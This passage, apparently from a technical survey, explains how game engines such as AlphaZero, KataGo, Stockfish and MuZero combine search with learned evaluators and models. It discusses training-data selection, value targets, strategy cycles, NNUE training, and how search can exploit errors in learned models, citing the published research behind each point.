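Braun tried a similar scheme in chess and gave it up. The fast searches used 43% of the search effort without supplying training positions, and chess games are short enough that results were less scarce. Braun also let a program decide how much search each position needed. The program gave many positions very little search, and the resulting players were 60 to 100 Elo weaker. Braun suggests that a shallow search mostly repeats the prior, so the network has little to learn from it.

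### Starting games from stored positions

Noise at the root does little for positions deep in a game if every game starts from the beginning. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* points out that AlphaZero often finishes a game before reaching such positions, and that it picks moves at random only in the first few turns. KataGo varies its games somewhat more by playing its opening moves directly from the policy and sometimes returning to an earlier position to try a different move.

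Go-Exploit, introduced in the same work, starts many training games from an archive of earlier positions. The archive holds positions from past games in two versions of the method and positions that the search examined in the other two. The designers trained each version 30 times in Connect Four and 9×9 Go, then compared the final networks' values with the results of games that each program played against itself. The table gives the mean squared errors.

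| Training method | Connect Four, played positions | Connect Four, searched positions | 9×9 Go, played positions | 9×9 Go, searched positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 0.196 | 0.161 | 0.293 | 0.244 |
| Go-Exploit, range of four versions | 0.151–0.170 | 0.108–0.136 | 0.214–0.241 | 0.165–0.179 |

Go-Exploit's values were more accurate than AlphaZero's even for positions from ordinary games played from the start, the only kind AlphaZero trained on. Wider coverage may be only part of the reason. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit had about twice as many game results to learn from for the same number of training positions. The comparison also measures accuracy against each program's own games instead of perfect play, so some of the difference may come from Go-Exploit's games being easier to predict.

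In 9×9 Go, the four versions of Go-Exploit won 75% to 80% of their games against AlphaZero a third of the way through training, but only 64% to 67% at the end. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) also saw Go-Exploit's early lead shrink in their own experiments for *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*. They suspect that Go-Exploit wastes games late in training, when the network has already learned most of the positions in the archive.

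Their method picks out the positions that the engine still misjudges. They define the regret of position t in a game that ends at position T as

R(t) = 1/(T − t) · Σ (V(i) − z)²,

where the sum runs over the positions i from t to the end, and V(i) is the search's value for the move it chose. A position has high regret if the search kept misjudging the outcome from there on. An additional network output learns to recognise such positions, including ones that the search examined but the game never reached. The program keeps a small collection of them and starts half its games there, favouring those with the highest regret.

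Between the time positions entered the collection and the time they left it, their average regret fell from 0.655 to 0.296 in 9×9 Go, from 0.828 to 0.638 in 10×10 Othello and from 0.848 to 0.657 in 11×11 Hex. This is close to a direct observation of self-play correcting errors, but it overstates the effect. Positions enter when their measured regret is high and leave when it is the lowest in the collection, so chance alone would produce some decline.

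The effect on playing strength is more convincing. Tsai and colleagues took a strong 9×9 Go network that won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size, and trained it further with each method. Ordinary self-play brought it to 70.2% and Go-Exploit to 69.2%, both within the margin of error. Training from high-regret positions brought it to 78.2%. The network still had errors that self-play could correct, but ordinary training games no longer reached them often enough.

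When Tsai and colleagues trained networks from scratch, their method averaged 77 Elo above AlphaZero over the three games. The ranking of the other two methods, Go-Exploit and AlphaZero, depended on the opponent. In Hex, Go-Exploit rated 38 points below AlphaZero against an earlier AlphaZero network, but it won 89% of its games against the independent program MoHex, compared with AlphaZero's 84%. Perhaps more varied training helps most against opponents that play differently from the engine.

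### When the training target is wrong

Exploration also damages the training data. If White reaches a winning position and then loses because of a randomly chosen move, the game trains the network to rate the position as bad. The average result converges to the position's value for players who sometimes move at random, but in a match the engine always plays its preferred move.

In *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers compared the game's result with three other training targets taken from the search tree. The first is the search's average value for the position, and the second is its average value for the most-visited move. The third, which they proposed, is the score of the leaf reached by following the most-visited moves down the tree, so it leaves out the exploratory moves.

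The first test of the targets was a one-player task, a corridor eight steps long with a reward of 0.1 at the far end. At every step the player could also leave the corridor, for a reward of 0 on one side or −1 on the other. After 40,000 training games, only the program with the new target had learned to walk straight ahead from every square. The other programs undervalued the corridor because exploratory steps into the penalty had lowered their estimates. The program trained on game results had visited the last square only 14 times, compared with 540 times for the program with the new target.

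In Connect Four and Breakthrough, a game in which pawns race across the board, programs trained on any of the three alternative targets learned faster and ended up stronger than those trained on the original target. The three alternatives gave similar results, so removing exploratory moves can't be the whole explanation. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that less noise in the targets may matter more in these games.

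The drawback of the alternatives is that they rely partly on the network's own estimates. The result of a finished game can contradict those estimates, but a search that ends at unfinished positions may only repeat their errors. Braun's work shows how severe this problem can be.

Braun trained a chess engine from scratch in two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, at a rental cost of about $43. An earlier version of the program stopped games at a length limit and used a search's estimate in place of the result. To save computing, it also searched positions late in the game only briefly and left them out of the main training data. The network therefore learned little about converting an advantage into checkmate, so more games reached the limit. More of the training data then rested on unreliable estimates, which made the network even worse. At the worst point,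 27% to 32% of games reached the limit, and 36% to 38% of new training positions used an estimate instead of a result.

Braun restored the late positions to the training data and added a full search where a game is cut off. The engine learned to finish its games again, but other settings changed too, so the effect of each change is unknown. The final engine still replaces some results with estimates, and it also lets a player resign a hopeless game. To check that resigning doesn't produce false losses, it disables resignation in a fifth of its games and counts how often the side that would have resigned goes on to draw or win.

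KataGo makes the training target more detailed by having the network predict the final score and who will own each point on the board, as well as who will win. A loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged, but if the network predicted that a player would hold a corner and that player lost it, the ownership error shows up at that corner. Wu found that these extra targets made learning noticeably more efficient.

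### Errors that neither player punishes

In self-play, both sides use the same network. If it rates an endangered ring of stones as safe, one side doesn't defend the ring and the other doesn't attack it. The ring survives, so training on the result reinforces the error. More games of the same kind won't correct it, which is why KataGo's developers later added positions from attacks on such rings to its training.

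In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) looked for errors that survive self-play in games small enough to solve. In Tic-Tac-Toe, where they could check every legal position, AlphaZero played perfectly. Yet its value estimate had a squared error above 3 in about 4% of positions. An error that large could be, for example, a score below −0.73 for a position that the player to move can win. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. In some, the policy chose the winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss.

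For larger games, Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero play 100,000 games in which it always chose the move its search liked least. This led it into positions that normal training would have skipped. They collected the endgame positions where the squared error of the value was above 1, and measured how far the policy and the value disagreed there. To do so, they converted the values of the positions after each move into probabilities,

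π_v(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b)),

and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the search's choice of moves and these probabilities. The last two columns show the same positions after a change to the training method.

| Game | Positions found | Value error | Divergence | Value error, changed training | Divergence, changed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
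| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 0.98 | 1.29 | 0.43 |

The changed method sometimes picks moves by the value output alone, so that this output has to be good enough to choose moves on its own. For each position, it also adds to the training data the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy whose score differs most from the original's.

The divergence is hard to interpret because it isn't zero even for perfect predictions. If one of four moves wins and the others lose, perfect values give the winning move a probability of only 0.71, so a search that puts all its visits there has a divergence of 0.34. The value errors are clearer evidence, but Grupen and colleagues kept only positions with large errors, and AlphaZero reached them by playing moves it would normally avoid. The averages therefore show how wrong the network can be, but are little evidence of how often it is wrong in ordinary games.

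Grupen and colleagues conclude that search hides these faults, since an engine can play perfectly despite them. That may be harmless until an opponent deliberately plays strange moves that lead the engine to positions where its values are untested.

### Strategies that beat each other in cycles

Training may fail to make progress even if each new version of an engine exploits the mistakes of the last. In rock paper scissors, a program that always plays rock loses to one that has learned to play paper, which loses to one that has learned to play scissors, which loses to one that plays rock. The fourth version beats the third but is the same as the first. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won at least 55% of its games against the current best, but every new version in this cycle would pass that test.

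*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that games such as Go contain enormous cycles of strategies. Suppose each player can use early moves to send n bits while both players can still win or lose. Then 2ⁿ different strategies can each announce a number, read the opponent's, and win or lose on purpose according to any table of results, including one in which the strategies form a cycle. In Go, each player can encode about 1,000 bits by placing stones on one half of the board, so the game has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

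These strategies are weak because they lose on purpose. At the other extreme, nobody can beat a perfect player over a pair of games with colours reversed, so no cycle can include one. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top, with large cycles at middling skill and ever smaller ones as skill increases. If so, a strong engine has fewer opportunities to cycle through strategies without improving. They suggest that search helps too, since a program that searches starts at a higher skill level and never has to pass through most of the weak strategies.

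Researchers tested the idea by creating about 1,000 players per game, varying the depth and random seed of alpha-beta and MCTS programs and making some of them try to lose. They then found the mixture of players that no single player could beat on average, removed its members, and repeated the process with the remaining players. The size of each group indicates how much cycling there is at that level of skill. In all the real games they tested, the groups were largest at middle levels of skill.

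They also simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every real game, while large enough ones almost always reached the best players. This supports training against a varied set of opponents, although always choosing the weakest improvement is a pessimistic model of learning.

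There is less evidence about high skill. The Go players in the test played on a 3×3 board, and no player in any of the board games had learned to exploit a particular opponent. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) also found differences among the games that supposedly share the shape. The amount of cycling was closely tied to strength among agents from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, but not in Hex.

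In full-size Go, KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat KataGo's adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so at least one cycle includes a superhuman player. Such cycles may well be rarer among strong players who learn from ordinary games, but KataGo's self-play never produced the adversary's strategy.

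## Deep search over a small network in Stockfish

A learned prior and self-play training may both protect an engine from its evaluator's errors, but Stockfish became strong without either. It has no policy network, and its value network learns mainly from stored scores instead of from its own wins and losses. Its search examines tens of millions of positions a second and returns the score of a single leaf instead of an average, so one badly overrated position could in principle decide a move. If deep search exploits evaluators' errors, the damage should be easiest to see in Stockfish.

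### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta search gives the same answer as minimax without scoring every leaf. In the earlier minimax example, move B was worth 0.54 to the engine. Suppose the engine searches B first, then move A, where the opponent's first two replies score 0.65 and 0.38. The opponent can hold the engine to 0.38 or less, so A is worse than B, and the engine skips the third reply. Alpha is the score to beat, here 0.54. Beta is the corresponding limit for the opponent, who will avoid any position that scores above it.

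The saving depends on the order in which the engine tries the moves. It would have scored all five leaves if it had started with A, but only three if it had started with B and then tried the opponent's best reply to A. The difference grows with depth. With 30 moves in every position, a search six plies deep has 729 million leaves, but alpha-beta needs to score only about 54,000 if it always tries the best move first.

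### Move ordering and reductions

Stockfish can't know the best move in advance, so it uses iterative deepening to guess it. It searches to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on, and each search starts with the best moves from the previous one. It also prioritizes promising captures and moves that have worked well elsewhere in the tree.

The order then helps determine how deeply the engine searches each move. Stockfish's *General terms* describes late-move reductions, which search moves far down the list to a lower depth. If one of them looks better than expected, the engine searches it again more deeply. Other rules skip some moves, such as quiet moves in a position that already looks too bad to rescue. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, these shortcuts can make the engine miss the best move.

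Stockfish narrows its search far more than alpha-beta could by itself. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, version 17 examined about 6.3 million positions to reach depth 30 from the starting position, whereas version 9 needed 208 million. Version 17's total is equivalent to multiplying the number of positions by about 1.7 for each extra level. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering and 30 moves per position would multiply it by about 5.5. The depth figure is only nominal, since Stockfish searches some lines much deeper and others less deeply.

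Like a policy network, move ordering and reductions determine how much of the search goes to each move. But programmers wrote these rules by hand, and the rules don't keep the final choice close to a prior. When the search ends, Stockfish plays the move with the best score.

### Quiescence search

If the search stopped every line at a fixed depth, it could easily exploit an error in the evaluation. Suppose a line ends with a queen capturing a defended pawn. An evaluator that counts pieces would score this as a gain of a pawn, although the opponent is about to take the queen. A search that maximizes this score would favour lines that end just after one of its own captures.

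Quiescence search prevents this by postponing the evaluation until the captures are settled. When Stockfish reaches its depth limit, it tries captures, then captures in reply, and continues until the position is quiet. At each step, the player to move can also decline to capture and accept the current evaluation. Stockfish searches this way because tactical moves "may confuse the static eval" (the score the evaluator gives without looking ahead), according to a comment in its source code quoted in *Quiescent Search* (2026).

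Developers can prepare the training data in a similar way. Linscott (2020), in *Pytorch NNUE training*, reports good results from leaving out positions where the best move is a capture. The network then learns mostly from quiet positions, the kind it scores during search. Quiescence search doesn't remove every tactical error, because a quiet move can also create a threat.

### The NNUE network

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a handwritten formula. Its replacement is an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, a design Yu Nasu proposed for shogi in 2018. Alpha-beta search needs a fast evaluator, and AlphaZero's large network was too slow. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that a much simpler network would still make an engine stronger, as long as it was better than the formula it replaced.

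*The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (Goucher, 2021) explains how an early version of the network works. Its input describes the position twice, once in relation to each king. Each description is a list of 41,024 zeros and ones. Each entry stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f4". At most 30 entries are ones, because the board has at most 30 pieces besides the kings. The first layer has a column of 256 weights for each entry and adds up the columns for the entries that are ones.

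After a typical move, most of this sum stays the same. If a knight moves, the program subtracts the column for its old square and adds the one for its new square. A capture requires one more subtraction. The program recomputes the sum from the full list only when a king moves. The remaining layers turn the two sets of 256 numbers into 32 numbers, then another 32, and finally one score. The first layer has about 10.5 million weights, and the others have only about 17,500 in total.

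Goucher puts the resulting speed at about 50 million positions a second, half the speed of the handwritten formula but 1,250 times that of Leela Chess Zero, which examined about 40,000 a second. In a later Stockfish test, switching off the incremental updates reduced the engine's speed by 46% and its rating by about 68 Elo points.

The network had to leave out some information to be this fast. For example, the early version received no information about whether a king could still castle. Goucher considers such gaps acceptable because the engine uses the network only at the end of a very deep search.

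Accuracy still matters, and it can matter more as the search grows. In 2023, Xu enlarged the first layer's output from 1,024 numbers to 1,536 (*Dev Builds » 20230531-0651*). When both networks examined 25,000 positions per move, the larger one was 27 Elo points stronger. But it was also slower, and in games with 10 seconds per player it lost slightly more often than it won. The two were about level at 60 seconds, the larger network was slightly ahead at 180 seconds, and the developers adopted it.

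### Training on search results

The first NNUE network in Stockfish learned from the evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth", according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*. These evaluations came from searches that used an earlier evaluator. Suppose that evaluator scores a position at 0.70, but a search finds a strong reply and lowers the score to 0.38. The new network learns to score the position near 0.38 without searching. When the engine reaches such a position at the edge of its search, it gets some of the benefit of searching further. *Chess AI* (2021) therefore describes the network as a "search depth multiplier".

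The training scores come from a search using the old evaluator, which is more accurate than the old evaluator alone. A new network that comes close to those scores can therefore surpass the old evaluator, and a search using the new network can produce still better scores. Goucher notes that producing the scores takes far more computation than training on them, because each one requires thousands of evaluations.

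Some training data focus on the errors that search exposes. In the forum discussion *NNUE training set generation*, one contributor describes a data set of positions where the evaluator's score differs from the searched score. They say the best recent networks used this set together with Leela Chess Zero games.

Leela became the main source of scores soon after NNUE arrived. In the same discussion, McMonigle says Leela supplied the scores for most of the positions used to train Stockfish 14. The release notes for Stockfish 19 mention hundreds of billions of training positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. Leela's network is different from Stockfish's and much larger, so it can correct errors that Stockfish's own searches would repeat, but an error remains if both engines misjudge a position in the same way.

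Developers can also mix in the results of the games from which the positions came. The training target is then

λ × score + (1 − λ) × result,

with both numbers on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. Xu trained first with λ = 1, which ignores the results, and let it fall to 0.75 or 0.7 in later stages. If a position scores 0.8 but the player goes on to lose, a λ of 0.7 lowers the target to 0.56. As in self-play training, repeated losses therefore lower the scores of overrated positions.

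These recipes come largely from trial and error. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) says that descriptions of how to build good training data are vague and don't explain why the methods work.

Stockfish now relies partly on self-play training through its collaboration with Leela, which learned from games against itself. Versions from before the collaboration are therefore a cleaner test of whether an engine needs such training.

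### Correction history

Stockfish also corrects its network's scores during a game. In *@Discord guys*, Chaly (2024) explains this method, called correction history, which Chaly programmed for Stockfish based on an idea from the developer of the engine Caissa. Stockfish records how far search results differ from the network's scores in positions with the same pawn structure. If the network rates White's position half a pawn too high with a certain locked pawn structure, Stockfish lowers the scores for other positions with that structure.

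The original change, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history*, gives more weight to deeper searches. It ignores positions where the best move is a capture, probably because the difference there reflects the capture more than the pawns. It also limits the adjustment to a small fraction of a pawn, so a few misleading results can't distort the scores much. Later versions keep similar records for other features of a position, such as the placement of knights and bishops.

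The corrections also show where the network is unreliable. In 2025, Monroe used them to adjust one of Stockfish's pruning rules (*Dev Builds » 20250105-2346*). Where recent corrections have been large, Stockfish now needs a clearer advantage before it stops searching a line early. KataGo likewise uses its search results to correct its network and gives less weight to scores it estimates to be uncertain.

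### How Stockfish tests changes

Both changes had to pass tests in games before the developers accepted them. Stockfish's testing system, Fishtest, uses volunteers' computers to play the new version against the current one. A change usually has to pass a test with 10 seconds per player and then another with 60 seconds, plus a small amount of time for each move.

Fishtest runs games until the change passes or fails. As results come in, it compares how likely they would be if the change brought a certain small gain with how likely they would be if it brought little or none. The change passes when the first probability is about 19 times the second, and fails when the second is about 19 times the first.

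Correction history passed the short test after 128,672 games, with an estimated gain of about 1.2 Elo points, and the long test after 97,422 games, with an estimated gain of about 1.6. Monroe's change took 545,504 games in the short test alone, with an estimated gain of about 0.7 points. These estimates are probably a little high, because a change is more likely to pass when chance favors it in the test games.

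A new pruning rule would be unlikely to pass testing if it led the search towards overrated positions often enough to lose games. The developers have therefore chosen the search rules and the network partly for how well they work together. But the tests are a poor way to detect errors that the old and new versions share.

### Ratings and championships since 2020

NNUE shows how much a better evaluator adds to a deep search. When Stockfish's developers added the network in August 2020, they reported a gain of 93 Elo points over the handwritten formula in 60,000 short games, and 89 points in another 40,000 games with more time and eight processor threads per engine. Stockfish improved even though the network roughly halved the number of positions the engine could examine.

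Stockfish 12, released the next month, was about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. In later tests by Stockfish with only five seconds per player, the gap was 174 to 217 points, depending on the openings.

The new evaluator also reduced the engine's need for exact endgame results. Stockfish 11 gained 16 points from tablebases for positions with up to six pieces, but Stockfish 12 gained only 7. The gain rose to 11 points for version 13, then fell to 3 for version 15. By then, the errors that Stockfish made in these endgames without tablebases rarely changed the result of a game.

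Two major releases followed in 2026. Stockfish 18 was up to 46 points stronger than version 17 and can search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. The developers say correction history and other refinements improved its play in fortresses, where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Stockfish 19 added up to 44 more points. The developers also removed a second, smaller network that earlier versions had used to save time, because it did badly in some positions.

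Stockfish has won every season of the Top Chess Engine Championship since season 18, in mid-2020. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the results. From season 18 to season 28, Stockfish beat Leela in ten 100-game finals, scoring between 52 and 58.5 points in each. Its 57.5 points in the 2025 final correspond to a lead of about 53 Elo. In April 2026 it beat Reckless, a newer engine that also combines alpha-beta search with an NNUE network, by 59 to 41.

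The matches against Leela show that a small network with a very large search can compete with a much larger network whose search examines far fewer positions. They don't isolate the effect of the search method, because Leela runs on graphics processors and Stockfish on CPUs, so the result depends partly on the hardware the organizers provide.

### Gains from search without a learned prior

The version of Stockfish that beat Leela 53.5 to 46.5 in mid-2020 still evaluated positions with a handwritten formula, which used no neural network and was not learned from self-play. An engine can therefore benefit from deep search without a learned prior or self-play training, although either may help.

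More time also made Stockfish stronger when it played against itself. In an older test in *Useful data*, one copy had eight minutes per game and the other had one, with extra time per move in the same proportion. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a lead of 218 Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. If the extra search had often led it into positions it overrated, it should have lost more games.

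Stockfish still gained strength from extra search time after it switched to a learned evaluator. In games with three sets of openings, a 20% difference in time was worth 41 to 43 points to Stockfish 11 and 32 to 38 points to Stockfish 12, which uses the learned evaluator. Stronger engines usually gain less from extra time, so the smaller gain isn't evidence that search was exploiting the network's errors.

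Perhaps the handmade pruning rules keep Stockfish away from the evaluator's worst errors, as a policy network might. Stockfish normally needs to find only its best move and show that the others are worse, so it can reject them with shallow searches. If users ask for its best two or more moves instead, it has to examine more of the alternatives thoroughly. The table compares the two settings, which gives further evidence on whether the pruning rules help in this way.

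| Best moves requested | Elo change with the same time | Elo change with the same depth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −97 | +46 |
| 3 | −157 | +54 |
| 4 | −199 | +60 |
| 5 | −235 | +64 |

Given the same time, the wider search makes Stockfish weaker because it can't look as far ahead. But when both versions have ample time to search to depth 18, the wider search makes it stronger. If the pruning rules were mainly protecting the engine from overrated moves, giving it more moves to choose from should have made it weaker. The rules seem to help mainly by saving time, at least for the choice of move at the root.

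## What happens when the rules of the game are learned too

AlphaZero, KataGo and Stockfish all search using the exact rules of their games. Their evaluators may score a position wrongly, but the moves in the search do lead to that position. Outside board games, a planner often has no such rules, so it has to learn a model of how its actions change the world, then search through the consequences the model predicts.

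Learning the rules adds a second source of error, because the learned model can predict an outcome that would never happen. Suppose a robot has to move a cup to the far side of a wall, and its model wrongly predicts that a hard push sends the cup straight through. The evaluator correctly gives a high score to a cup on the far side, so the search selects the push over the longer path around the wall. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that such errors can be rare in the training data and still dominate planning, because an optimizer concentrates on the action sequences that benefit from them.

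### MuZero's three functions

MuZero combines AlphaZero's search with a learned model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain that AlphaZero's search uses the rules to find the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero's search uses three learned functions instead:

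- The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last eight Go boards or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

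MuZero applies the representation function once, at the root, and the dynamics and prediction functions once for each new leaf. The game supplies the legal moves at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search can try illegal moves or continue past the end of the game.

To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of a real game, feeds the moves into the dynamics function one by one, and compares the predictions with what happened. The loss is

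Σ [ℓʳ(u, r) + ℓᵛ(z, v) + ℓᵖ(π, p)] + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs from the current position to five moves ahead. The three ℓ terms measure the errors in the predicted reward r, value v and policy p. Their targets are the real reward u, the result z and the search's shares of visits π. For video games, z is the reward over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rest.

### Value-equivalent models

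The formula never compares a hidden state with the real position, so MuZero's hidden state can leave out whatever doesn't help predict rewards, values and policies. Earlier planners often learned to predict the next observation, down to every pixel of a video frame. Most pixels don't affect the score, so a network can use much of its capacity on scenery and still fail to track a small ball that decides the game.

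The aim is a value-equivalent model, one that gives the same values as the real environment even if it represents the environment differently. He and colleagues give the formal definition. Over k steps, a policy earns an expected total of

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv(sₖ),

where the r's are rewards, v(sₖ) is the estimated value of the state reached, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if it gives the correct total for every combination of them.

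The difficulty is that MuZero's training data come from games it has played, while search tries to find a better policy than the current one. Suppose an agent always turns left at a junction. If its model is right about the left turn but wrongly predicts a large reward for turning right, the model has no error on the training data, yet the search will choose to turn right. New games can correct this mistake, just as they correct an overrated position in AlphaZero's training.

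### Blurred boards and steady values

The learned rules work well in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, then gave it up to 10 seconds. It gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. Across 57 Atari games, however, results improved only up to about 100 simulations per move and then declined slightly.

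In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained small MuZero networks on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. They added a network that turns hidden states back into pictures, to show what the model predicts. The predicted boards stayed clear for a few moves but were blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball soon blurred or disappeared.

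One MuZero search in Gomoku included a stone placed on an occupied point and a line in which White completed five in a row after Black had already won. MuZero still predicted a win for Black, so the search gained nothing from these illegal moves. In general, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, because MuZero is trained to treat a finished game as a state that no longer changes.

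Averaging the imagined values also helped, but only in some games. In Go, individual values became less accurate with every move, but their average over 15 or 30 moves was much closer to the average for the real positions, because some values were too high and others too low. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference, apparently because most of the errors were in the same direction.

Guei and colleagues found that more simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, which the agent had already mastered. In Breakout and *Ms. Pacman*, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. They suggest that accumulated errors in the imagined values may be the cause. If the search were exploiting those errors, its own estimates would rise as scores fell, but they don't report whether the estimates rose. Breakout and *Ms. Pacman* are also one-player games,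 so no opponent's choices offset the search's bias toward overrated outcomes.

### Errors away from the familiar policy

He et al. tested how far MuZero's model can be trusted for policies other than the one that gathered the data. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total in the real environment. Even for the agent's own policy, the predictions were nearly exact over short horizons but became steadily worse over longer ones.

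The researchers then checked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also gave inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agents learned later. If a model's estimates don't show that a policy is good, searching the model more deeply won't help to find that policy.

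These measurements give the size of the errors but not their direction, so they can't show whether the model overrated unfamiliar actions. The planning tests show how much the errors matter. When He and colleagues removed the learned prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior and enough simulations, it beat playing directly from the prior in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the gain was much smaller than with the exact rules. In Breakout it never beat the prior.

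The prior mainly saved time when the rules were exact, but when the rules are learned, it also seems to keep the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, researchers confirmed that searches guided by the prior followed sequences with smaller prediction errors than unguided searches did.

The tests probably exaggerate the problem for MuZero as people normally use it. They replaced the value network with random playouts of up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, but training had covered only 10, 10 and 5 steps respectively. MuZero's normal search stops at the leaf and uses the prediction function to estimate its value, so it depends less on the model's distant predictions.

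### How much planning adds during play

Even an accurate model may add little once the policy is strong. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested MuZero on eight tasks: three in simulated robot control, two Atari games, a small version of *Pac-Man*, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and 9×9 Go. They switched search on and off at different stages. In the table, 0% is a random policy's score and 100% is the full program's.

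| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, only looking one step ahead in training | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose moves in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from search during training. Search during the final test was important only in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum. In the other tasks, the policy had apparently already learned most of what search could have added.

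Hamrick and colleagues also tested trained agents with more search than they had used in training. Across the tasks other than Go, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower with 625 simulations per move than with the usual number. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator raised scores by only about 2 points, so errors in the model were not the main reason that planning added so little.

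The most striking failure occurred when Hamrick and colleagues used the exact simulator but replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn without consulting the prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. Sokoban, for instance, has five possible actions, so a five-step search examines each one once and picks the action with the highest value. This did much worse than following the policy. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value function is probably least accurate for the actions the policy rarely chooses.

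This is strong evidence that search can exploit a learned evaluator even when the rules are exact, and that the prior can prevent it. It doesn't show that every evaluator needs a prior, since Stockfish works without one. But Stockfish's network learned from a huge variety of positions, and its search checks an attractive move many levels deep. A search that looks one step ahead and takes the highest of five scores can't reveal an error in those scores.

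Too much search can also make results worse in unfamiliar surroundings, even with the exact rules, though the decline then starts later. In *Pac-Man* mazes unlike those in training, search with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. With the exact simulator, scores did not begin to fall until 3,125 simulations per move.

### An agent that cheated its imagined game

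In the best-known case of model exploitation, an agent learned entirely inside its model. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the video game *Doom* in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a model to predict what would happen next. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, to survive as long as possible in games generated by the model.

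In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither method works in the real game. The controller also had access to the model's hidden state, which made the flaws easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the imagined game less predictable. The model gives a range of possible next frames, and a setting called temperature determines how randomly the program picks among them. They trained controllers at five temperatures and measured average survival in time steps. The maximum possible was 2,100, and random play in the real game lasted 210 steps on average.

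| Temperature | Imagined game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller achieved a nearly perfect score in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Part of this failure happened without any exploit, because at such a low temperature the imagined monsters never fire, whatever the controller does, so it has nothing to learn from. At 1.15, tricks that depended on exact predictions no longer worked reliably, and the controller did better in the real game than in the imagined one. Further randomness made the imagined game too hard to learn from.

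### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Exploitation is a particular concern in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn from a fixed set of records and cannot correct its model by trying things out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore reduce the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a).

Here r(s,a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, u(s,a) estimates the model's error there, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 2, a plan with a predicted reward of 12 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 6. A plan with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 8, so the agent prefers this safer plan.

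Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's real result is at least as good as its penalized score. But nobody knows the true error, so in practice they estimate it from the variance the model predicts.

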